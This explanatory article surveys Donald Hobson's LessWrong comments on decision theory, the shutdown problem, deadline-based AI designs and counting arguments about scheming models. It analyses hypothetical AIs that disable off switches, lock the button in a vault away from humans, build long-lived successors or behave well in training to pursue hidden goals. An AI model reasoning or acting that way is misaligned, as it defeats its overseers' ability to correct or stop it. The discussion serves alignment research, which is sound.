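# Donald Hobson's comments on LessWrong: recurring arguments and exchanges

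## Who Donald Hobson is on LessWrong and what the comments cover

Donald Hobson is a frequent commenter on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence where readers vote on posts and comments, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research. Much of the informal writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, appears on these two sites. His contributions are largely objections. He typically replies to someone else's proposal in a few sentences, relying on an invented case in which the proposal goes wrong.

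In his one-line public biography on LessWrong, Hobson says he has a Cambridge mathematics degree (an MMath) and is doing postgraduate study at Edinburgh. In October 2025, his profile page showed 3,379 points of karma, the forum's running score for each user, along with 53 posts and 1,224 comments, or about 23 comments per post.

Hobson's posts are a smaller body of work than the comments. The twenty that Hobson published between April 2022 and February 2025 have modest scores, with a median of 15 points and a high of 52 for "A Data limited future". Five of the twenty are questions to the forum. One, from September 2023, asks what is wrong with an approach to a "utility switch button problem", inviting the kind of objection that Hobson makes to others.

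### How the two forums work

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning, in 2009, after three years of writing on a group blog about bias and belief. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, and this is a large part of why the forum has so much material on AI and decision theory. Users comment on posts and reply to each other's comments, so one post can have several separate arguments beneath it.

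The LessWrong team asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that readers think a comment is correct. In 2022 the team began testing a second vote on comments, for agreement and disagreement. jimrandomh and other contributors to the forum's wiki give a scale on which a user with Hobson's karma adds 2 points with an ordinary vote and 7 with a strong one, while a newcomer adds 1 with either. A user's karma is the sum of the scores on everything the user has written. Hobson's averages under three points an item, which one or two readers' votes would supply, so his total reflects years of steady commenting more than acclaim.

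The Alignment Forum is harder to enter than LessWrong. It opened in 2018, and only some 50 to 100 members can post there without review, according to its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Those members can also promote a LessWrong comment to the Alignment Forum, where it gets a separate score marked with the Greek letter omega. Hobson had 370 of these points in October 2025, so people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum had rated some of Hobson's writing, though the points do not establish that Hobson is a member.

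The founders of the AI Alignment Forum preferred a website to journals and conferences partly because a website publishes at once and lets many readers rate quality, which they compare to peer review. A proposal can therefore go public before any referee has seen it, and much of the checking happens in the comments. Even a four-sentence objection can matter, because it stays attached to the proposal. In one thread included in *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, Hobson discussed overseeing a language model by reading its written reasoning. Hobson imagined a model that produces a terabyte of such text every minute, which people could do little more than search for suspicious words or hand to another AI. Two years later, a user named Dakara returned to that comment and asked Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, to respond to it.

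Theoretical objections of this sort have also become less typical of the field. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful AI that arrives without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Ten years later, Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, describes that approach as more or less standard in an increasingly empirical field. In a 2026 entry in *Q Home's Shortform*, a page of running notes, Q Home (2022) complained that too few people discuss alignment ideas outside this approach and proposed that LessWrong pay people to do so.

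### Utility, corrigibility and counterexamples

Many of the proposals Hobson responds to describe an AI by its utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the AI prefers. Such an AI is rarely certain what an action will lead to, so it compares actions by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If an action has two possible outcomes, with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the first has probability *p*, its expected utility is *p*·*u*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*u*₂.

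Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 100 to finishing its job and 0 to being shut down before the end. If the chance of shutdown is one half, its expected utility is 50. If it can disable its off switch, doing so guarantees that it finishes but lowers its utility by 10, to 90. Since 90 exceeds 50, a machine that simply maximizes expected utility will disable the switch, even if no one has given it a wish to survive. This machine lacks corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.

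Corrigibility is hard to pin down, as Hobson pointed out in a 2025 comment. In a sense, an empty Python terminal is already a corrigible AI, because it does whatever the user tells it to do, provided the user can write the instruction in Python. Hobson granted that something seems to be missing from the terminal, but found it hard to say what, because the line between a corrigible AI and a neat feature of a programming language is blurry. A second example bears on whether the terminal is safe only because it is weak. Hobson imagined an extremely fast program for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a long list of small logical conditions. Combined with a proof checker, the program could prove theorems, and combined with an airflow simulator, it could design wings. It would be very powerful but would still only answer the question it receives.

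Most of the disputes over AI designs depend on counterexamples. Suppose a designer claims that an agent built in a certain way will never interfere with its off switch. A single situation that meets all the designer's assumptions, and in which the agent does interfere, refutes the claim, however contrived the situation is. But it doesn't show how often the failure would occur or whether a small repair would remove it. One odd case is also weak evidence against a claim about what usually happens. The designer can always reply that the case breaks an assumption and so isn't a counterexample.

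Hobson can also be found on the other side, defending a general model against a list of exceptions. The occasion was a post that set out "myths" about a subject and the "reality" behind each. An argument of that kind runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual account states that things are thus and so.
2. In reality things depart from that account.
3. Therefore the usual account is a myth.

Hobson replied with a parody in the same format. Hobson called it a myth that ball bearings are perfect spheres, since real ones have slight lumps from manufacturing, and a myth that gravity pulls things straight down at 9.8 meters per second squared, since the force varies with the local geology. Hobson wrote that anyone can do this for any topic: "Everything is approximations. The only question is if ..."

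The parody attacks only the third step. If the same reasoning would make it a myth that ball bearings are spherical, the critic has to show that the departure from the model is large enough to matter. LessWrong has a stock phrase for the general point, "perfect rolling sphere," which comes from a joke about a physicist who bets on horse races by first assuming spherical horses. The site's entry on the phrase adds that the idealized sphere is often a good approximation, and that one probably cannot analyze the realistic case before understanding the idealized one. Hobson's reply returns the burden of proof to the critic, but it does not show that the approximations under attack in that post were good ones.

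### The range of subjects

In March 2025, the Alignment Forum's list of Hobson's comments had several dozen entries, mostly from 2022 onward, and showed only the opening lines of many long ones. The profile adds a handful from later in 2025. Together these are a small part of Hobson's 1,224 comments, enough to show that certain kinds of argument recur but not how often Hobson uses them.

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, is one recurring subject. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The problem is different when the other player is a copy of oneself. A participant in one thread proposed handling this case with two probabilities: *p*, that the copy cooperates if the player does, and *q*, that the copy defects if the player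 does. With the textbook payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5 − 4*q*. If both probabilities are 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so the player should cooperate.

Hobson asked where *p* and *q* come from, though he did not dispute this sort of calculation. Neither choice causes the other, so any connection between them is logical. If a copying machine deletes a random 0.001% of the neurons, and you know that you are the original, how would you calculate the two numbers, even in principle? One could copy many people and count the matching pairs, but this would give a correlation across people. The player needs to know what this particular copy would do if the player's own reasoning came out differently than it actually does. Philosophers call that a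 logical counterfactual, and there is no agreed method for evaluating one.

Hobson also wrote that two agents with perfect knowledge of each other's source code should in theory cooperate if both follow logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though it were deciding the output of every copy of its own reasoning. A user named JBlack disagreed, arguing that each agent would have to verify that the other reasons consistently. Because the agents are alike, each would then also be verifying its own consistency, which no consistent system containing arithmetic can do. Elsewhere Hobson described agents that search all proofs below some enormous length for a proof of "if I cooperate, then they cooperate", and cooperate if they find one. JBlack's objection holds for the perfectly rational agents but not for these, because each needs only a single proof about a single choice.

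In a comment on bargaining, Hobson discussed the "ROSE value", a proposed rule for dividing gains. Under this rule, a customer named Alice should pay a baker named Bob one cent for a loaf that he would otherwise throw away. Hobson asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way. He then supposed that Bob telephones Alice before baking and tells her the ingredients cost $1. If Alice is sure to want bread and values it highly enough, she would commit to paying $1.01. The rule may be the same in both cases, but Bob and Alice apply it at different times. Hobson also considered the case where Alice has only a 50% chance of wanting bread. If she pays only when she takes the loaf, the price has to exceed $2 for Bob to make a profit on average.

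Hobson's comments on machine learning are often practical. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, and Hobson described how this test can mislead. Suppose every important event produces ten nearly identical news articles, and a developer splits the articles at random. The test then covers events that are also in the training data, so the model can pass even if it is hopeless at predicting new ones. If a fifth of the articles go into the test, a given test article has about a one in two million chance of having none of its nine near-copies in the training data. Software can remove exact copies, but rephrased ones are harder to catch.

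Some comments are less careful. After skimming one paper, Hobson complained of finding no clear definition of "ALU", the quantity it seemed to report. The user JanB replied that the abbreviation does not appear in the paper and asked whether Hobson meant AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.

Another group of comments concerns forecasts about AI, including replies to the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman on how far intelligence translates into power. In 2025 Hobson answered a post predicting that companies which train AI for separate tasks would outcompete those trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Hobson wrote that if one robot is trained as a plumber and another as an electrician, neither can help when you get an electric shock from the tap, and that training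 on a few very broad tasks instead more or less produces an AGI again. The example shows that problems can fall between specialties, but not that a market of specialists would fail, since human plumbers and electricians are separate trades too and a householder can call both. Hobson made a separate argument in the same comment that if companies sell automation for every task, one of those tasks will be building an AGI.

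Hobson also comments on subjects far from AI, including alcohol, office interiors and the evolution of culture. Alignment researchers reply to Hobson mainly on technical matters. Steve Byrnes has replied about how an AI might come to reflect on itself, David Dalrymple about what it would mean to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and John Wentworth about a design for an AI that does not interfere with its shutdown button.

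## Counterexamples to designs for safe AI

On January 21, 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, published *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* on the Alignment Forum. The shutdown problem is to design a capable agent that obeys a shutdown button and does not try to influence whether anyone presses it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had struggled to design an agent that had both features and also wanted any agents it created to have them. Wentworth proposed a design meant to have all three features in a very simple setting, and hoped that readers would find what went wrong next.

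### Two subagents and a veto

The agent acts, the button is either pressed or not, and the agent sees which and acts again. Wentworth assumes a utility function *U*₁ that rewards the AI's ordinary work and another, *U*₂, that rewards shutting down. Nobody knows how to write such functions for a real machine, but MIRI's paper had also assumed them, and doing so lets the analysis focus on the button.

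The AI contains two subagents, parts with their own utility functions and a say in what the whole does. If they agree on an action, the AI takes it. If either one vetoes, the AI falls back on a default action, such as doing nothing. Subagent 1 pursues *U*₁ and reasons as if the button will certainly stay up. Subagent 2 pursues *U*₂ and reasons as if the button will certainly go down. Given what the AI has observed, they maximize

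E[*U*₁ | do(button = unpressed)] and E[*U*₂ | do(button = pressed)].

Here E is expected value, and "do" is the do-operator. This operator treats the button as if someone had set it from outside, so that nothing the agent does can affect it.

Wentworth expected the subagents to agree that subagent 2 would run the AI if the button went down and subagent 1 would run it if the button stayed up. Each gives up control only in a situation it treats as impossible, so both see the deal as excellent. Until the button's position is settled, the vetoes keep shutdown possible. For example, subagent 2 would presumably block a successor built to pursue *U*₁ forever. Since both subagents treat the button as beyond anyone's influence, neither should have a reason to manipulate it. Hobson attacked this last claim, the one Wentworth was least confident of.

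### The paperclip lottery

Hobson imagined that someone had entered the AI in a lottery. If the AI wins, it gets a great many paperclips, which subagent 1 wants, and becomes harder to shut down. Neither subagent would veto a plan to make sure that the button stays up if the AI wins, because the plan raises both of their averages. Subagent 1 averages over the futures in which the button stays up, and the plan adds a future full of paperclips to that set. Subagent 2 averages over the futures in which the button goes down, and the plan removes the win, which is unusually bad for subagent 2, from that set.

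Wentworth did not see how the subagents could imagine such a plan. Both expect to have no influence over the button, because nothing in the models that drive their decisions is causally upstream of it.

Hobson answered with three equally likely cases:

- **A:** the button goes down, and *U*₁ = *U*₂ = 0.
- **B:** the button stays up, and *U*₁ = *U*₂ = 0.
- **C:** the AI gets control of the button, with *U*₁ = 6 and *U*₂ = −6.

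The AI's only choice is whether to press the button in case C. If it does, the button stays up only in case B, so subagent 1 expects 0. The button goes down in A and C, so subagent 2 expects ½(0 − 6) = −3. If the AI does not press, subagent 1 averages B and C and expects ½(0 + 6) = 3, while subagent 2 has only case A left and expects 0. Each subagent gains 3 if the AI keeps the button up in case C, so they agree to do it.

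But no future has improved, because Case C is as likely as before and still yields 6 and −6. A hospital could raise its survival rate in the same way by transferring its sickest patients the day before they die.

Wentworth replied that neither subagent considers a case in which the AI controls the button, and suggested that Hobson was using an ordinary conditional instead of the do-operator. With an ordinary conditional, a subagent would evaluate an action by the cases in which the button goes down, including cases where the action itself pushed it down.

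### What the do-operator changes

The post *Stop buttons and causal graphs* applies the same operation to a diagram whose arrows run from an AI's actions to events in the world and then to the AI's utility. The operation erases every arrow into the stop button, sets the button's value by hand, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

Ordinary conditioning on "unpressed" therefore excludes some of Hobson's cases, while the do-operator keeps all three and overrides the button in each. Neither Hobson nor Wentworth recalculated the lottery this way. Under the do-operator, each case keeps its probability of one third. If the utilities attach to the cases themselves, subagent 1's expected utility is ⅓(0 + 0 + 6) = 2 and subagent 2's is ⅓(0 + 0 − 6) = −2, whatever the AI plans to do in case C.

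| | AI presses in case C | AI does not press in case C |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1, ordinary conditional | 0 | 3 |
| Subagent 2, ordinary conditional | −3 | 0 |
| Subagent 1, do-operator | 2 | 2 |
| Subagent 2, do-operator | −2 | −2 |

If the utilities also depended on the button's position, the 2 and −2 would change, but the two columns would still match. A plan about pressing the button makes no difference once the do-operator has fixed its position. And if manipulation takes any effort, a subagent that loses utility from that effort has a reason to veto it.

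Another commenter recalled that MIRI had already considered a similar failure, in an agent that assigns zero probability to the button being pressed. Such an agent may build a device that presses the button whenever things go badly. Because it is certain that the button won't be pressed, it concludes that things will not go badly. Wentworth confirmed this and said that the do-operators avoid the problem. Hobson had found a real flaw, but in a design that Wentworth had not proposed. Hobson accepted the explanation: "Yes. I was assuming a standard conditional for the button."

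### A button that nobody can reach

Hobson then had only two further objections to the corrected design. One was that the AI cannot make a coherent statement about the button, since one subagent assigns probability 1 to a press and the other assigns 0. Wentworth told a different commenter that the probability implied by the whole AI's behavior would mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power. On that view, the AI may still act consistently, but the implied probability is useless for predicting whether the button will be pressed.

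The false beliefs can also cost the AI money. The commenter jessicata noted that the AI would bet that the button is independent of the person pressing it, and would lose to anyone who knew otherwise. Wentworth hoped to avoid this inefficiency but did not think it necessarily fatal. One possible fix was to add a subagent that cares only about winning such bets and uses an unaltered model of the world. Wentworth had no good argument for or against the possibility that this subagent would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

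Hobson's other point is more serious. Neither subagent expects people to have any effect on the button's position, so neither has a reason to let people near it. But both care a lot about reading the button correctly, because they have bet control of the AI on the result, and a person could interfere with the reading by cutting the wires or standing between the button and the camera. Hobson concluded that both subagents would very much want the button kept in a high-security vault, "surrounded by sensors and no humans."

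*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* already admits part of this. The design makes no attempt to keep the button working or to protect its operators, and the AI would not particularly care if it killed them as a side effect of something else. In the comments, Wentworth also agreed that subagent 2 would not veto the button's removal. These points describe an AI that is indifferent to the button and its operators, whereas Hobson described one with an incentive to keep people away. Wentworth tried to reassure another critic by saying that the AI would interfere with the button's signal only to make it more accurate. A vault is one way to do that, so the AI could fully satisfy Wentworth's claim about manipulation while its operators remained unable to shut it down.

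*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a similar problem in a related design, which a commenter on Wentworth's post credited to Jessica Taylor. On rare occasions a hidden mechanism either jams the button or presses it, and the AI cares only about what happens on those occasions. Pushing the button then has no effect, so the AI has no reason to push it or to stop anyone else from pushing it. But people who find the button jammed may turn to other means, such as bombs, so the AI prefers to prevent this, perhaps by psychological manipulation. The other problem is the bad bets that jessicata described. Both designs go wrong because the AI plans for worlds in which pushing the button doesn't affect whether it goes down.

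In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose work had prompted Wentworth to think about subagents, proposed an approach that does not rely on false beliefs about the button. Thornley's agents have preferences only between histories of the same length, so no preference would lead them to give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown.

### Hobson's own switch

Hobson had tried to design a similar button in September 2023, in the question about a "utility switch button problem". The button decides, at a single moment, which of two utility functions the AI will pursue from then on. The AI's expected utility has two parts, one from futures in which the button is pressed and one from all other futures. A policy is efficient if no other policy raises one part without lowering the other. Efficient policies range from maximizing only the first part to maximizing only the second, and the range has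 no gaps if the AI can also choose between policies at random. Hobson argued that the range must therefore contain a balanced policy, under which the AI would not spend resources to move the button either way.

A reader tested this on the example of a robot that fetches coffee with a cat in its path, and an off switch that people can use just before it reaches the cat. Hobson listed six options for the robot and thought the design would choose at random between two of them. In both, the robot heads for the cat. In one, it leaves the switch alone and expects people to turn the robot off. In the other, it prevents anyone from using the switch, which the design was meant to leave alone.

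Hobson later added a note to that answer calling the whole approach "irreparably flawed". The note describes a button with a 50% chance of going down and a coin flip that decides whether the AI receives paperclips or staples. If the AI can use paperclips only when the button stays up, and staples only when it goes down, then without interference it receives something it can use half the time. It could make sure it always does by building a device that makes the coin follow the button, or one that makes the button follow the coin. With either device, the button still goes down half the time. The two devices look identical in terms of actions, probabilities and utilities, but only the second tampers with the button. Hobson concluded that a design must account for the direction of cause and effect.

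The lottery objection relies on the same flaw. In both stories the AI arranges for the button's position to match its luck, and a rule based only on correlation counts the match as a gain. The do-operator fixes this by cutting the causal arrows into the button while leaving the arrows out of it. Subagent 1 would still benefit if the coin's result depended on the button, but not if the button's position depended on the coin. Hobson's undated note may come from before or after the exchange with Wentworth.

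### Deadlines and successors

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, proposed replacing the shutdown button with a timer. He also proposed that designers specify only the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than try to specify everything people value.

Hobson asked whether catastrophe had to be avoided forever or only for a fixed period, such as ten years. If forever, the AI might foresee a future in which tiny robots have taken everything apart to build computers that store detailed records of the old world and use them in some complicated calculation. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the calculation's moral worth, which is very hard to specify. Banning all such futures could give up a great deal of value, but allowing them all would let real catastrophes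 through.

A fixed period avoids that question, but an unfriendly AI can wait for it to end. Hobson suggested that the protective AI could instead block every powerful AI that human experts had not approved, and recognize their approval by a cryptographic key. Hobson called this tricky but maybe doable. Dalrymple answered, "Yes, it's the latter," and pointed to a prize for work on the keyholders. In response to the objection, Dalrymple had settled a choice that the list left open, and much of the answer came from Hobson.

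Hobson also criticized the timer. In Dalrymple's construction, an agent still running at the deadline receives a penalty *C* times as large as the most it could gain from its task. An agent that overruns with probability *r* expects to lose *r*·*C* times that gain, so risking an overrun can be worthwhile only if *r* is at most 1/*C*. With *C* = 100, the best policy shuts down on time with at least 99% probability, if a reliable way to shut down exists.

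Hobson objected that an agent unsure of the time would carry on in case its clock was wrong. The penalty largely deals with this, since such an agent usually risks far more by stopping late than by stopping early. Hobson also objected that an agent that builds successors has no reason to give them a time limit. The penalty doesn't help with this because, as Dalrymple explained in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, no term in the agent's reward depends on what happens after the timer expires.

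Wentworth, commenting on the same timer, gave a reason an AI might build a long-lived successor. A laundry robot with ten minutes left to run might create an AI that lasts for years and gathers resources, then promise those resources to anyone who helps it fold laundry now. Dalrymple added this kind of trade to the caveats and agreed that the timer does not prevent it.

### Testing the definitions

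Wentworth's requirements cover what an agent wants as well as what it does. Hobson's 2025 remark that an empty Python terminal is already a corrigible AI shows why that distinction matters. The terminal stops when the user tells it to and never manipulates anyone, so it passes the tests about the shutdown button. The test about successors is harder to apply, because a user can start a program that keeps running after the terminal closes, and the terminal has no preferences about that program. A definition that only forbids certain behavior counts the terminal as corrigible, while one that requires an agent to want to remain correctable excludes it, along with other tools that nobody needs to worry about.

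The do-operator also has trouble with copies of the AI. Wentworth expected the design to fail when someone predicts the AI by simulating it, and thought the remedy was presumably to set the button in every simulation at once. That requires a logical counterfactual, which Hobson had shown, with the example of the imperfect copying machine, to be hard to evaluate. In a December 2024 question, *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, Hobson gave the example of supposing that π = 3 and asking what that would imply.

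JBlack's objection about consistency applied to perfectly rational agents, and JBlack allowed that a real program could implement a limited, flawed version of logical decision theory. Hobson's agents, which search all proofs shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, are programs of that kind. Löb's theorem explains how they can cooperate even though their rule for cooperating looks circular. By the theorem, if a system can prove that a statement's provability would imply its truth, it can prove the statement itself. Here a proof of mutual cooperation would lead both agents to cooperate, so the condition holds, and a large enough search finds the proof.

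Hobson also noted that the halting problem, the impossibility of a general test for whether a program ever stops, is a worst-case result, and that most agents are easier to analyze. But proof search does not solve Hobson's puzzle about the copying machine, because proof search requires the other player's exact code and the original does not know which neurons the machine deleted.

### Hobson's channels

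Hobson had less to offer when the user TekhneMakre asked for definitions. Hobson had proposed that an AI should exert influence only through channels that people had deliberately made good at carrying it, such as a robot's wires and motors. TekhneMakre asked how anyone would detect such a channel, and whether a shockwave from a bomb counts as influence sent through the air. TekhneMakre also pointed out that evolution can produce good channels too, since it has made viruses good at changing what cells do.

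Hobson replied that viruses optimize their own spread, not the death of all humans, so using them to kill everyone would go beyond the channel's purpose. Hobson thought the answer about the shockwave might depend on why the AI wanted it. Hobson saw a bigger flaw: different people might each build one link, from A to B and from B to C, until the links formed a channel that nobody wanted or knew about. Hobson hoped to formalize the idea mathematically, but so far had only "a fuzzy intuition that says yes in some cases, no in others".

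## Disputes about what training puts inside a model

Wentworth's shutdown design starts from utility functions, whereas developers of a modern AI start with a neural network, whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the network does well on examples, and people then have to infer what it has learned. Some use a counting argument, reasoning that training will probably produce a certain kind of model because there are more possible models of that kind.

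### Schemers and bad students

In this debate, a schemer is an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, sets out a counting argument for expecting one. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since giving the right answers for now serves nearly all of them, while other models need a fairly specific goal to score well. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which concludes only that the many ways of ending up with a schemer give the possibility substantial weight.

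Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning falsely predicts that training will nearly always produce overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples and fails on others. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that generalizes must give the right answers on examples it hasn't seen, while one that overfits can give any answers on them.

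Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. With 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million functions that assign a sum to every pair. Training on 992 problems fixes the answers to those problems and leaves the rest open. Of the functions that remain, the share that gets more than half of the new problems right is so small that their software rounded it to zero. Yet networks learn to add from such training, and wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse.

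Networks can generalize badly. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks got nearly every training example right but under 53% of the test examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though bad networks were close by in parameter space.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome gets equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing a die roll by faces gives each a one-sixth chance, but dividing it by orientations in space implies that dice would come to rest on their corners, and "either it happens or it doesn't" gives any event a 50% chance. Without the principle, one can't infer from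 the number of possible schemers how likely training is to produce one. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Counting the comments

Under the essay, Hobson wrote, "We can salvage a counting argument," and added that it is all about the comments (notes in a program that the computer ignores), not the code.

Hobson treated a network with one megabyte of memory as a Python file of that size, which holds 8 million bits. The file could fit the training data by storing it in a lookup table. If the table takes up half the file, the remaining 4 million or so bits can hold anything, so there are about 2^4,000,000 such files. The file could instead contain a short program that captures the pattern. If that program takes ten kilobytes, 7.92 million bits remain free for comments, and files containing the program outnumber files containing the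 table by a factor of about 2^3,920,000.

In general, a program of *k* bits in a file of *N* bits has 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ variants, so shortening the program by one bit doubles the number of variants. The ratio between two programs' counts doesn't depend on *N*. Once a network is big enough to hold the table, making it bigger therefore gives memorization no further advantage. This agrees with the finding that wider networks never generalize worse, but it doesn't explain why they usually generalize better.

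Hobson's method also gets the addition example right. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, while a line of Python that adds two numbers takes a few hundred. Belrose and Pope's parody fails because it counts each function once, regardless of how long a program the function needs. By their own figures, specifying one such function takes about 179 megabytes, so a one-megabyte file could express almost none of them.

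They also parody arguments from simplicity by arguing that training should prefer an overfitting network that gives the same answer to everything outside its training set, because this is simpler than working out the right answers. Hobson's count can also be used to answer this, because such a network still has to store the table of training answers.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had used counting arguments in a talk, proposed nearly the same fix in the same comments. Hubinger gave the example of fitting points that lie on a straight line. Many programs draw that line, because one can keep adding comments or other useless bits to the shortest one, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and many ways to memorize the points. Hubinger granted that counting functions does not work but said that the arguments worth making had always counted parameter settings.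 A commenter recalled that a draft of the essay had also blamed the error on counting functions instead of parameter settings, so the two sides were closer on the source of the mistake than the published essay suggests.

Belrose still rejected Hubinger's version because it requires a definite fact about which algorithm a network implements. Belrose denied that there is one, or that a network works like an idealized computer program. This objection also applies to Hobson's Python file, because a file has a sharp boundary between code and comments, whereas a network may have many parameters that each matter slightly. Hobson had called the comparison a slight oversimplification, and Hubinger agreed that nobody understands real parameter space well enough to count in it effectively.

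Even a correct count of each kind of network might not predict which kind training finds. In another comment, Hobson pictured the region where training can settle as a blob covered in tentacles, and labeled the comment highly speculative. Most of the volume is in the blob, but training from a random start usually reaches a tentacle first, and random wandering carries the network into the blob only later. If that picture is right, the most numerous kind of network may turn up only after long training.

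### From short programs to schemers

With Hobson's repair, counting works as a method, but it favors schemers only if the programs that scheme are short. Belrose told another commenter that whether more parameter settings correspond to schemers than to well-meaning models is an empirical question, and that the claim that they do could easily be false. Carlsmith also finds discussions of simplicity in this debate "often problematically vague."

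The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes later tried to supply the missing step. He compared a program containing the words "The goal is helpfulness" with one that contains only "The goal is" and takes its goal from whatever garbage data comes next in memory. The second program is shorter, and almost every goal it could end up with is one nobody wanted. Its spare bits determine what the AI pursues, unlike those in Hobson's file, which do nothing.

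Byrnes's program must also be able to plan and deceive, which takes additional bits and computing time. Byrnes accepted that counting is evidence against a network having such abilities, but argued that people debating powerful AI already assume it has them. Byrnes agreed that counting arguments are negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

The critic Byrnes was replying to had already cited an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues. The researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. Randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Countless strange goals would have fitted those episodes equally well, so simply counting goals would lead one to expect another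 failure, while a preference for short programs predicts roughly what happened. The experiment is weaker evidence about scheming because, as Byrnes noted, a program of that kind was far from capable of it.

### What "trying to win" explains

Byrnes's program has a slot for its goal, and Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks have one. They use the term goal realism for the opposing view, that an AI's goal is more fundamental than its behavior and could be changed without changing the machinery that pursues it. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many rules of thumb for particular situations, and people may then describe the result as having a goal. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was "an argument in the alternative," which anyone who rejects the principle of indifference can ignore. It is for readers who would restrict the principle to whatever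 is most fundamental and might therefore apply it to goals but not to behavior.

Hobson defended goal realism using the example of a chess-playing AI. A giant table could describe the AI by listing when it moves a pawn, castles or takes a knight with a bishop. Saying that the AI is trying to win at chess is far more compact and yields similar predictions.

Belrose and Pope can accept all of that, because their reductionist already allows that people may interpret an AI as having a goal "that compactly explains its behavior." Besides, the phrase "trying to win" is short only because it leaves out the hard part, working out the winning moves. A program that predicts the AI's play has to include that calculation or many rules that approximate it, and the network could contain either.

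A better test would be to edit the network, since the AI's record in ordinary games would look the same whether or not it has a separate goal. If it does, a small change should make the same AI lose on purpose as skillfully as it used to win. Belrose and Pope expect otherwise, citing the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that such flexibility is inefficient because a network would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal.

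Predicting a chess bot's moves also doesn't show what its goal would be outside chess. *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal chess moves, but only a few still look that way in the real world. An AI that would bribe its opponent and one that has no representation of an opponent could play identical games. Hobson's description predicts the next move well, but worries about scheming concern situations outside the game.

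Belrose and Pope add that an explicit objective inside a system can be a poor guide to what the system does. They imagine hospital software that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not blackmail the administration into canceling surgery, because such a plan lacks the simple features that the scorer learned to associate with safety. The example is an argument against inferring a system's goal from a component's label. It is a weaker objection to Hobson's criterion, since "picks the plan with the lowest score" is still a compact and accurate description.

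Looking inside the network might settle some of these disputes, but Hobson did not expect it to be easy. In a 2025 comment, Hobson predicted that a smart AI will have a fairly detailed simulation of the consequences somewhere inside it before it does competent harm. People might still fail to stop the AI, because it considers too many possible actions or because they cannot understand the simulation. Hobson wrote that even with a perfect simulation of physics and a virtual camera they could place anywhere in it, people could miss subtle harms because the world is too big to watch all of it.

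### A paper from the future

A user named Razied raised a different worry about what a model has learned, in a discussion with Hobson about a system that pairs a language model with a program for proving mathematical theorems. Hobson asked which part was more likely to contain a hidden optimizer, a learned process with aims of its own. Razied chose the language model, because someone has to think of the theorems worth proving. Razied argued that a model that imitates papers written up to 2023 would resist producing a correct solution to alignment, since people had not found one in its training data.

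Hobson answered with a calculation. In training, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the one that follows. Suppose a prompt asks for an alignment paper and the model gives a 50% chance that a solution follows. Each time none follows in the training data, the model loses at most −log₂(½), or 1 bit, compared with a model that was certain none would. At 99%, the loss would be about 6.6 bits. If such prompts are rare, training puts little pressure on the model to stop producing solutions.

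The calculation shows that a good predictor could produce such papers, but not that they would be correct. The 50% covers every text that looks like an alignment paper, and plausible but wrong papers surely outnumber correct ones.

Razied proposed getting around the resistance by putting a future date in the prompt, such as an introduction to AI alignment from 2045. The model would then have to predict who wrote the book. Razied saw no danger if it only extended the progress of human mathematics. But a more capable model might infer that people were unlikely to solve alignment by then and that the author must be an AI. It would then write what it predicted that AI would write, so if it predicted a misaligned AI, it would produce a misaligned text.

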